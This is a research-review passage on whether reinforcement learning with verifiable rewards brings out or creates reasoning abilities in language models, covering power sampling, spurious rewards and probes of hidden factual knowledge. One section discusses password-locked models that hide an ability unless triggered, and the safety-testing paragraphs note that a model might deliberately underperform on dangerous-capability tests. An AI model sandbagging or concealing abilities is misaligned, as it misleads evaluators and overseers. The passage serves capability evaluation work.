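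On problems with two to ten operations, GRPO raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever problems the model was trained on. On longer problems, pass@128 improved consistently when the model was trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, some of which the base model could still solve within 128 attempts. This training also helped on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard worked less well.

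Zhang, Neubig and Yue conclude that RLVR extends what a model can solve only when pretraining has left room for improvement and the practice problems lie at the model's *edge of competence*, where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. This would explain why Yue and colleagues found no such gains on common mathematics and coding benchmarks, since pretraining covers those subjects heavily.

The models also needed some pretraining on a problem's setting. In another experiment, pretraining included problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, but only two-operation problems in a second. GRPO then trained the model equally on both settings, with problems of all lengths. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the model failed to transfer its skills to that setting, even after GRPO. With 1%, it learned to solve problems of up to 20 operations there.

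These models had just 100 million weights and were trained only on generated arithmetic. The experiment shows that the two conditions can explain the conflicting results, but it doesn't show where the edge of competence lies for a large model with varied training.

### Training for longer

If progress from a low success rate is slow, some apparent limits may only reflect short training. NVIDIA researchers tested this in *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, by training a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. They used a KL penalty but occasionally replaced the reference model with the current one.

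The odds formula shows why replacing the reference model matters. Suppose training multiplies the odds of success by 148 before the penalty stops it, and the starting success rate is 0.001%. The first round ends at 0.15%. If the penalty then measures distance from this new model, the second round can reach 18% and the third 97%.

The NVIDIA researchers reported that the trained model beat the starting model at every number of attempts on many tasks, including some that the starting model never solved. Gains tended to be largest where the starting model was weakest, and on some mathematics benchmarks the advantage disappeared when both models had many attempts. The starting model had already learned from the solutions of DeepSeek's R1, so the procedures that the training strengthened may have come from R1.

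### Producing the first success

The most direct remedy when no attempt succeeds is to sample more, but this takes a lot of compute when successes are as rare as Gemma's. Developers can usually do better by changing the problems or giving the model some help.

A *curriculum* presents problems in a planned order, typically from easy to hard. Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend choosing problems that the model fails on a single attempt but solves within a larger number of attempts, and repeating the selection as training proceeds. Problems that were too hard at first are selected once the model has learned to solve somewhat easier ones.

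Training only on easy problems may not be enough. When Park and colleagues trained their smallest model only on three-number puzzles, all three runs failed. The model learned only to format its answer correctly, which earned a small reward. The same happened when they left out the hardest four-number patterns. Training only on four-number puzzles worked in all three runs. Variety also helped. One of three runs succeeded with a random 30% of the patterns, and all three succeeded with 50%.

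Developers can also supply part of a solution. The five-step problem with a 30% chance of success on each step has a success rate of only 0.24%. If the prompt contains the first three steps, the model has to complete only two, and its success rate is 9%. Suppose practice raises the success rate on each of those two steps to 90%. If the developers then supply only the first two steps, the model succeeds 24% of the time. If practice raises each further step to 90% before the developers withdraw another, the success rate never falls below 9%, and it is still about 20% when the model first has to solve the whole problem alone.

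This method requires a correct worked solution to supply the opening steps, not just a final answer. The model must eventually learn to write those steps itself, so it must be given fewer of them as training continues.

A few complete demonstrations can have a similar effect. In Qu's experiment, 100 combined examples made the Qwen models succeed often enough for GRPO to improve them, provided they had already learned both operations. If they had learned only F, 100 examples were too few, but 300 were enough. In *Select and Improve*, demonstrations of two-part chains allowed RLVR to extend the skill to longer chains.

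On a larger scale, developers can add a stage of *mid-training*, in which the model learns to predict text chosen to prepare it for RLVR. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that mid-training followed by GRPO did 10.8% better on their hardest problems than GRPO alone when both used the same total computing power. But mid-training and demonstrations both bring in solutions from outside the model, so a gain that depends on them does not show what RLVR could achieve alone.

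### Abilities hidden behind a password

In all these experiments, researchers have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it had an ability before training. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this with password-locked models, which imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. They could use the password to confirm that a model had an ability, then test whether other methods could bring out that ability without the password.

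A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to fully restore the hidden ability. Fine-tuning on one ability could also unlock others, including some that the researchers had locked with different passwords. Reinforcement learning, which used only a score for each attempt, often succeeded too but was less reliable than training on good demonstrations. This is expected from the policy gradient, since a locked model may seldom produce a strong response for the training to reward.

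Quick improvement after a few demonstrations does not prove that a model already had the whole ability. A locked model and one of Qu's Qwen models that had learned F and G separately both fail nearly every attempt, and both may improve quickly this way. The locked model already has the complete ability, but the Qwen model, as far as anyone can tell, has only its parts.

How far the improvement spreads is more informative. If demonstrations in one subject restore performance in another, the model can hardly have learned the second subject from them, so it must already have had the ability. The number of examples also matters, because a handful can supply little information.

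The abilities of locked models may be easier to bring out than abilities that are hidden for other reasons. The researchers created the lock through fine-tuning, so a little more fine-tuning may undo it. An ability that a model has never used in any context might take more work.

### What a failed attempt at elicitation shows

A run of failures puts an upper limit on a model's success rate, but only for the prompt, settings and problems in the test. Gemma failed all 9,600 attempts at Qu's test problems. An evaluator could have correctly concluded that its average success rate was below about 0.03%, but not that it was far from being able to solve such problems, since 150 training updates were enough for it to start solving them.

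When RLVR fails to produce an ability, the model may lack it, or it may be that no rollout happened to succeed. More rollouts, easier problems or a few demonstrations can help distinguish these cases. The model more likely lacks the ability if varied prompts and good demonstrations also fail to elicit it and the model fails tests of the component skills. Those tests can mislead, though, because some of Qu's models could perform G only within a longer solution.

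Success is easier to interpret, but if the ability appears only after training, the training may have created some of it.

AI developers and government institutes test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, partly to decide whether a release is safe. A model's failure on such a test is stronger evidence about what a user could get from it by similar means than about what someone could achieve by training it further. Anyone with enough computing power can do that training once the weights are public. A model's score could also understate its ability because the model deliberately underperformed.

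For a safety test, how much training an ability requires may matter more than whether training elicits the ability or creates it. A model that already has every component of a dangerous skill may need only a hundred examples to combine them. Testers can look for such cases by fine-tuning the model on good demonstrations and testing the component steps separately, and they can report how many attempts and how much training they used. But nobody can write demonstrations of hidden abilities that exceed those of human experts, and these may be the most important abilities to test for.

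## Getting better answers without a reward for correctness

If a base model already has an ability, there should be ways to bring it out other than rewarding correct answers. Researchers have tested this by changing how they sample from the base model, supplying the first word of its response, letting a trained model choose some of its tokens, and training it on a single problem or with random rewards. How much a success proves depends on what the method adds. A sampling procedure that uses only the base model's own probabilities can't add knowledge, so the base model could already produce any answer the procedure finds. A method that uses tokens from a trained model may also bring in something that model learned in training.

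### Power sampling

Karan and Du reasoned that if RLVR only sharpens the base model's distribution, sampling from a sharpened distribution should give the same gains without training. Their method, power sampling, sharpens the distribution over whole responses instead of single tokens. It aims to draw each response in proportion to its probability under the base model raised to a power α, which they set to 4.

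Software can't draw from this distribution directly, because it would have to add up the probabilities of every possible response. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only has to compare two responses at a time:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The software picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
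3. The software keeps either the old or the new version, at random, with odds that favour the more probable one.
4. After ten such rewrites, the model writes the next block, and the process repeats until the response ends.

If the rewrites came from ordinary sampling, the method would always keep a new version that was more probable than the old one. Otherwise, the chance of keeping it would be the ratio of the new probability to the old one, raised to the power α − 1. With α = 4, a version half as probable as the old one would replace it one time in eight. Karan and Du draw the rewrites at a temperature of 0.25 and adjust the rule to match. With enough rewrites, the method produces a sample from the sharpened distribution without using an answer key.

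They compared the method with GRPO training on MATH problems. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one answer per problem:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO on MATH | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came within four points of the trained model in mathematics and beat it on code, which the training did not cover. With many attempts per problem, it also solved as many MATH500 problems as the base model, while the trained model solved fewer. Responses averaged 679 tokens with power sampling and 671 after GRPO, so length does not explain the difference between the two methods. However, power sampling's rewrites multiply the number of generated tokens by about nine. A low temperature, which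 requires no extra computation, produced over three quarters of the gain on MATH500.

Later work casts doubt on the explanation for these scores. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that with realistic amounts of computing, such samplers never reach the sharpened distribution. They behave more like a search that keeps the most probable text it has found. A much simpler search used Qwen2.5-7B to write 16 responses in parallel and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable and copied them. It scored 70.0% on MATH500, compared with 70.6% for a faster variant of power sampling.

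Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the sharpened distribution closely, using the base model's own log-probability as the reward. Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short answers, which are usually more probable than long ones because they have fewer token probabilities to multiply. The instruction-tuned version did not collapse. It scored 78.4% on MATH500, compared with 75.4% at a low temperature, and 41.0% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 35.1%. Mild sharpening, with α = 1.5, even raised this model's pass@k at large k, so sharpening does not always reduce coverage.

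*Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the best exponent for sharpening differs from question to question. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) show in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* that power sampling can make correct responses more probable but still make a later vote among samples less accurate, because it suppresses moderately probable responses that the vote depends on.

### Borrowing tokens from the trained model

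Power sampling did much worse on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained using GRPO, on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Training raised the average success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%. They ran power sampling on the base model with the same limit of 8,192 tokens per response:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
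|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 10.0% | 9.6% |
| Base model, greedy decoding | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Base model, power sampling | 9.6% | 13.8% |
| Trained model | 23.1% | 22.9% |

Power sampling gave no meaningful gain over greedy decoding. The rewriting also damaged long responses. Compared with ordinary sampling, the share without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition roughly doubled. On MATH500, power sampling gained only 2.4 points. This was probably less than Karan and Du's gain partly because ordinary sampling in this study already used a temperature of 0.6.

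Zhang, Lu and colleagues then let the trained model make some of the base model's choices. At every step, both models read the same text, and the base model samples the next token as usual unless the two disagree on which token is most probable. In that case, the trained model's choice is used. The models disagreed at about 4% of positions, and the base model wrote the rest. The success rate rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training (95% interval 77% to 109%). On MATH500, the same procedure recovered 89% of the gain for Qwen3-8B and 87% for Llama-3.2-3B.

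Training may have taught the model more than the 4% figure suggests. Responses averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is roughly 250 choices per response. Each choice also affects what the base model writes next, and these responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's own. Most importantly, the procedure needs the trained model at every step, both to find the disagreements and to choose the tokens, so the result does not show that the base model could make these choices by itself.

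Several experiments tested whether a simpler method could make the choices. When the base model began with the trained model's usual opening word and used its own most probable token at each disagreement, it solved 14.7% of problems, well short of 18.4%. A rule that inserted "Wait", a word the trained model often uses before checking its work, lowered the success rate to 4.5%. Some of the problems solved were ones that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. In the successful responses to those problems, about three quarters of the changes replaced ordinary content words, and fewer than 3% involved opening words, pauses such as "Wait" or the prefix "Re-".

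Finding the important positions is easier than choosing the right token at each one, and that choice may be most of what training teaches. The base model's own uncertainty predicts very well where the two models' distributions differ most. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this uncertainty to speed up power sampling. Its method rewrites mainly around the tokens the model is least sure of, which makes sampling up to 12.6 times faster with similar accuracy.

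The result still supports part of the elicitation view, because the base model can evidently carry out many solutions once something else makes the difficult choices. With 256 attempts, the combined procedure solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the trained model was larger than chance would explain, but its lead over the base model may be due to chance. The procedure can therefore benefit from the trained model's choices without losing all the variety that training removes.

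### Opening words

Every response from the combined procedure began with "Alright", because the trained model nearly always opens that way. To measure this word's effect alone, Zhang, Lu and colleagues made the base model begin with it and continue without help. Its success rate rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, an increase equal to 35% of the gain from training. The word contains no information about any problem, so the base model must already have had the ability behind this increase. Longer openings were no better, and "Alright, I" gave 11.6%.

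The effect can be much larger. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) raised Olmo-3-7B's score on MATH500 from 42% to 78% by starting each answer with the same two tokens, a full stop with two line breaks and then "Okay". The version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. For Qwen3-14B, starting with "Alright" and a comma raised the score from 72% to 87%. The researchers found these openings without an answer key. They took 20 openings that the base model was already likely to use, sampled 16 answers to each of 30 problems with each opening, and picked the opening that made the answers agree most.

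Reinforcement learning raised the probability of these openings from 14% to 65% in Olmo and from 4% to 58% in Qwen. After the first two tokens, the base and trained models made similar predictions when given the same text. Small differences can still add up over a long response, as the AIME experiment shows.

"Okay" also made Olmo's responses longer, from an average of 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but the extra length cannot explain the whole gain. Some other openings led to responses about twice as long as those with "Okay" and scored below the unaided base model. When the researchers cut off all responses at the same length, "Okay" was ahead at every limit from 1,000 tokens upwards.

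The cause is the training text. Before any reinforcement learning, Olmo had learned from written examples of reasoning, 83% of which began with "Okay". Wang, Dravid and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the text and repeated part of this training. When its responses began with "Chicken", the model then scored 37.2% on MATH500, compared with 2.4% after training on the unedited text. In another run, they put "Okay" in front of questions in the training text. The model then responded to "Okay" by writing a new question, and its score fell to 0.2%.

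These results show that a base model can have a whole way of working through problems that it uses only after the right cue. Olmo's base model learned its way of working from the thousands of worked solutions it had trained on, so its training in reasoning began before reinforcement learning. The researchers found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, which may have seen fewer such examples.

The two studies give different estimates of how much an opening matters. They used different models and different reinforcement learning, and an opening word explains a smaller share of the gain when training takes a model further beyond its base version. Problem difficulty is not the whole reason for the difference, because the openings also brought Olmo and Qwen3-14B close to their trained versions on the 2024 AIME.

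### Training on one problem

If training mainly changes how a model uses its abilities, a few problems should be enough. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, copied to fill each batch. Its MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems that included this one. Almost every problem they tried raised the score by at least 30 points. The exceptions were problems so hard that the model rarely earned a reward.

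One of the problems that worked is to find the wind speed that puts a certain pressure on a sail. The base model usually got as far as the last step, the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.70. The stored answer is 12.8. Out of 128 attempts, the base model gave 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% and 12.8 in 6.3%. The verifier therefore accepted the slightly wrong 12.8 and rejected the more accurate 12.7, but training on this problem still improved the model's mathematics.

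The model learned to solve its one training problem almost every time within 100 steps, but its scores on other problems kept rising for more than a thousand steps. They rose in every branch of mathematics on the test. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that one well-chosen mathematics problem can also improve results in physics, chemistry and biology. A model can't learn geometry or chemistry from being rewarded for the answer 12.8, so the knowledge must have come from pretraining, and the reward must have strengthened habits useful for many problems.

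Some of these habits are trivial, such as putting answers in the expected format. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that this may account for most of the gain from some training problems and a large part of the gain from the full set. They also trained the model with no reward for answers, only a term that encourages more varied output, and its MATH500 score rose by 27.4 points. Such a large gain without any information about correctness shows that the model started far below its best.

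### Random and wrong rewards

An even more direct test is to give rewards that have nothing to do with correctness. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under several kinds of reward. It scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training and gained the following:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| An incorrect answer chosen as the label | 24.1 points |
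| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 points |
| An answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 points |

Random rewards should have no effect on average, since they favour every response equally often. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to GRPO's limit on changes in a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token at 1% probability can rise only to 1.2%. A token at 90% can rise to 100%, an increase of only 11%, so the limit never stops it from rising. But both tokens hit the limit when they fall by 20%. Training can therefore make common choices more common even with random rewards.

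This helps if the model's most common approach is also a good one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing code, even though nothing runs it, and these responses tend to be more accurate. Their share rose from about 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards, according to *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects post by Lambert, one of the paper's co-authors. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly concludes that training with random rewards and this limit mainly changes how varied the output is, and does not draw on information in the rewards.

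The effect depends heavily on the model family. Shao, Li and colleagues found that the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also gained from most of the rewards. OLMo 2 gained only from correct ones, and Llama 3.1 only from rewards that carried some information about correctness. Conclusions about RLVR drawn only from Qwen models may therefore reflect Qwen's pretraining more than RLVR.

Changing the prompt can also raise scores. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the team raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt using only what they call a spurious prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, measured their gains from baselines that were too low. They think a method meant to improve reasoning should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

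Another explanation is that Qwen's pretraining data included the test problems, in which case almost any training might make the model recall more of the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that such contamination makes results on these benchmarks unreliable. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the internals of Qwen models and attributes the effect of spurious rewards to layers that switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. But its tests assume that every question whose answer changed from wrong to right had leaked into pretraining, which is part of what they are meant to show.

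If there were contamination, the answers would still be latent, since a memorised answer is in the model before training. But contamination would weaken the claim that training brought out an ability, because memorised answers do not count as an ability on Harding and Sharadin's account.

### Format and reasoning inside a model

Better formatting alone can account for a large gain. If a model finds the answer to 60% of problems but formats only half of its answers as the verifier expects, it scores about 30%. Formatting every answer correctly would double its score without making it better at mathematics.

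Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, separated the two effects in a study from September 2026. They graded every response in two ways. Strict grading required both the correct answer and the right format, as the training reward did, while lenient grading ignored the format. The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with 600 steps of GRPO:

| Model | Strict score | Lenient score | Correct format |
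|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After training | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Before training, with added features | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

The strict score more than tripled, but the lenient score rose by only about three points, well within the margin of error, so nearly all of the measured gain came from changes in answer format.

The last row of the table comes from an experiment on the model's activations. The researchers trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that describes each set of activations as a combination of a few *features* from a long list. They used the same list for the base model and all later versions to follow each feature through training. Most of the change was in about ten features, mainly near the model's output. The features that grew stronger were active on arithmetic signs, line breaks, mathematical typesetting and the starts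 of new steps. Some that grew weaker were active on the things and units mentioned in the problem. Adding the strengthened features to the base model's activations, without changing any weights, reproduced the effect of training.

Another 2,000 training steps at a constant learning rate raised the lenient score further, to 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the base model in that test, and 98.3% of answers had the correct format. Du and colleagues also found features that the trained model needs for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its lenient score on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%. Forcing them to be active in the base model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that training had added in that comparison. The improvement in arithmetic was therefore harder to copy into the base model than the improvement in formatting.

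A further test used 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with greedy decoding, answered incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the untrained model solved all 29 at least once. Its average success rate was 23.5%, so it could already solve these problems, but not reliably.

This is clear evidence of elicitation, but only for easy problems and a small model. The base model had specialised in mathematics during pretraining, and a sample of 29 problems could miss exceptions. Even if 10% of all such problems were beyond the base model, a sample of 29 would have about a 5% chance of including none of them. The study's tests of cause and effect gave clear results only for the model with 1.5 billion weights, and were inconclusive for the models with 3 and 7 billion.

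### How much of a gain may not be new reasoning

The results are easier to compare as shares of the gain from training with correct rewards. The figures for worked examples come from a comparison by Du and colleagues, in which training raised the score from 39.6% to 76.0% on GSM8K and from 36.0% to 61.4% on MATH500.

| Method | Base model | Benchmark | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 67% |
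| Power sampling | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 87% |
| Power sampling | Qwen3-4B | MATH500 | 18% |
| Random rewards | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 74% |
| Two opening tokens | Olmo-3-7B | MATH500 | 109% |
| One opening word | Qwen3-4B | AIME | 35% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Small Qwen model | GSM8K | 97% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | Small Qwen model | MATH500 | 36% |

These shares overlap, so they can't be added up. For example, the opening word of a response can change its length, format and method at once. The shares also depend on the starting point. A base model sampled at a temperature of 1, with no example of the expected format, scores far below its best, so a simple trick can raise its score a lot.

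On easy benchmarks, then, most or all of a reported gain may come from better formatting, a better choice of tokens or a more suitable style of reasoning. A fair comparison would give the base model a good prompt, a low temperature and the same token limit as the trained model, and would accept correct answers in any format. The effect of response length is harder to isolate. Longer responses are often better, but openings that only made Olmo write more did not help, and neither did forcing Qwen to write "Wait".

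Much more of the gain on AIME remains unexplained. Power sampling did no better there than greedy decoding, and an opening word recovered about a third of the gain. Most of the rest came from choices that only the trained model could supply. The base model may have been able to make those choices under a prompt nobody has tried, or it may have learned to make them during training.

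## Facts a model stores but fails to recall

When a model solves a mathematics problem only after training, it is hard to tell whether it already had the solution, because it may have worked out the answer from other things it knew. Simple facts are a cleaner test because a model can't normally derive them. For example, it can't normally work out a book's author from the title, so a correct answer must come from memory or a guess. If a model begins to answer such questions correctly after training on unrelated facts, the training can't have taught it those answers.

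A model is less likely to guess correctly when a question has many possible answers. For *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues therefore chose questions about people's spouses, books' authors, products' manufacturers and musicians' record labels. They left out professions and capital cities, which a model can often guess from a short list, and birthplaces, where a city and a country may both be correct.

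### Ranking the possible answers

Gekhman and colleagues compare what a model knows with what it expresses by applying their ranking measure to two kinds of score. The measure is the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer scores higher. *External* scores use only the probabilities the model gives to tokens, such as its probability of writing the answer, or of replying that the answer is correct when asked to judge it. *Internal* scores come from a probe that reads the model's activations. A model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal score ranks the answers better than every external score does.

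One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, so "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" are both correct, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The model Gemma-2-9B gave the possible answers these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
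| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model is more likely to write "Volvo" than any wrong answer except "BMW", so three of those pairs are ranked correctly. "Volvo Buses" adds none because it is no more likely than any wrong answer. When the model judges the answers, it scores "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equally, and a tie does not count as a correct ranking. The probe scores both correct answers above all the wrong ones, but its highest score is still below one half, so this measure shows only that the activations favour the correct answers over the wrong ones.

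The study tested three models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, on about 1,700 questions. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the stored answer if it was not among them. The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%, as it would be if the probe ranked 70% of pairs correctly and an external score ranked 50%. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

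On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though it was never sampled. That share falls to 7.2% if we count only questions where no sample was correct in any wording and the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. The 7.2% is about one in eight of the questions that sampling never solved.

These answers limit how much a good selection method can help. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly, and picking the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7%. When the researchers added the stored answer to the candidates, the probe picked correctly 32.0% of the time. To gain those further eight points, the model would have had to sample the stored answers itself.

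### Does the probe supply the knowledge?

A probe is a trained classifier, so it might have learned the answers instead of reading them from the model. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues used a linear probe and trained it on 2,000 other questions, which contained no information about who wrote the books in the test. For questions about marriages, they also ensured that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse.

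They also tried to keep the probe from learning something easier than correctness. A probe trained on made-up wrong answers can succeed by spotting text the model would never write. If the training includes questions the model can't answer, the probe may learn to detect whether the model knows the answer, which does not help it choose between two answers to the same question. The researchers therefore used only questions the model answered correctly with greedy decoding, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one the model had sampled for the same question. Halving the number of training questions made little difference to the probe's performance.

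With these precautions, the probe is unlikely to have contained the facts. It could still use clues that don't amount to knowing a fact, such as a surname that suits the language of a book's title. But the wrong answers came from the model's own samples, and many of them probably fitted such clues equally well.

Another objection is that the probe may be unnecessary. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe scored a valid conclusion above an invalid one in 96% of comparisons. The difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" was higher for the valid conclusion in 89%. Moving the cut-off between the two answers alone raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Most of the apparently hidden information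 was therefore already in the output probabilities. In a model with 8 billion weights, the probe's advantage over these probabilities was under one percentage point.

A badly placed cut-off can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because a ranking does not depend on any cut-off. One of the study's external scores, the model's probability of judging an answer correct, is close to the measure Villuri and colleagues recommend. This score did better than the other external scores in every test but worse than the probe. The study tested only three external scores, though, and a better prompt for judging answers might narrow the gap further. The evidence from *Inside-Out* is strong for small models and one wording of each question, but weaker for larger models.

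### Answers that appear after a hint

Hints provide evidence that doesn't depend on a probe, because the model has to write the answer itself. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, gave six models definitions and asked for the words. One definition described the belief that countries should manage their international relations without consulting others. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. When the prompt added that the word begins with u, the model gave the correct answer, "unilateralism", in all 20 attempts. It never gave that answer in another 20 attempts without the letter.

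For the English words that a model had missed 21 times, giving it the correct first letter raised its success rate by 50 percentage points compared with trying again without a hint. With a wrong first letter, the model was less likely to produce the correct word than if it had just tried again. Another 20 attempts without a hint recovered only about 11% of the words.

A one-letter hint can have such a large effect because it rules out the model's most likely wrong answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes "isolationism" 99% of the time, the correct word "unilateralism" 0.4% of the time, and other words beginning with "u" 0.1% of the time. The chance that all 21 attempts miss the correct word would be about 92%. If the hint only excludes words with other first letters, the probability of the correct word rises to 0.4/0.5, or 80%.

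Xia and colleagues could not tell whether the first letter helped the models retrieve a particular word or only narrowed the search for any word that fit the definition. But the models almost never produced invented words when given the first letter, so they probably did not construct the words from the letter and the definition.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested a similar hint on factual questions by starting 16 models' responses with the first token of the correct answer. For answers at least two tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, while a random first token lowered accuracy. The hint corrected about two thirds of errors when the correct first token had been the model's second to fifth choice, and under a third when it had ranked below the top thousand.

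The hint comes from the answer key and gives the model information about the answer, so some of the corrected answers may be better guesses. The models also rarely found the right start without the hint. When Sok and colleagues searched over possible first characters without using the answer key, accuracy rose only slightly because the models still ranked their own wrong start higher.

### Stored and missing facts in stronger models

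Probes need access to a model's activations, which companies do not release for their strongest models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues therefore used only a model's behaviour to test whether it had stored a fact. They asked 13 models about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with eight attempts at each question.

A fact counts as stored, or *encoded*, if the model can usually supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it in the original article. It counts as *known* if the model can usually answer each of four questions about it without the passage. Two direct questions follow the order of the article, and two reverse questions invert it. For the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, a direct question would be where Oasis first played, and a reverse question would be which famous band first played at the Boardwalk.

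GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall a quarter to a third of all the facts, and with reasoning they still failed on 11% to 12%. Smaller models lacked many more facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither encoded nor known fell from 85% in the model with 1 billion weights to 23% in the one with 27 billion. Failures to recall encoded facts became more common as the models grew.

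The strongest models had trouble with rare facts mainly because they failed to recall them. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Among encoded facts, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Reverse questions were also harder for nearly all the models, but not when the models could choose from several answers. The models therefore seem to have stored the connection in both directions, even when they could produce the answer in only one.

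The two tests are not equally strict. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds once in either of two tasks, but as unknown if the model misses any of four questions. This difference widens the gap but does not explain all of it, since GPT-5 directly recalled only 83% of encoded facts even when the questions followed the order of the article. A passage of about 100 words may also help a model guess. The researchers tried to select facts that the passage would not give away, but a model that can name a band after reading its history may have stored the fact less firmly than "encoded" suggests.

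Training can also make recall worse. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model for one subject lowered its exact-match score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 65.0% to 44.0%. Its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed the same or rose slightly. Those tests cover different facts, and exact match can mark a correct answer wrong for its wording, so the comparison suggests, but does not prove, that the model still had the facts it no longer produced.

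### How reasoning helps with one-step facts

Calderon and colleagues found that models trained to reason could use reasoning to recover 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they did not recall without it. For facts they had not encoded, the range was 5% to 20%. We would expect this difference if reasoning helps a model find stored facts, but it is less obvious how a chain of thought could help with a question that has no steps to work through.

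In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this with three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. The weights are the same in both modes, so any difference comes from how the model uses what it has stored. With up to 100 attempts per question, reasoning raised pass@k at every k, often by more at large k. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, it nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's pass@k at some values of k. About 90% of these questions involve only one step, and reasoning did not help more on the multi-step questions.

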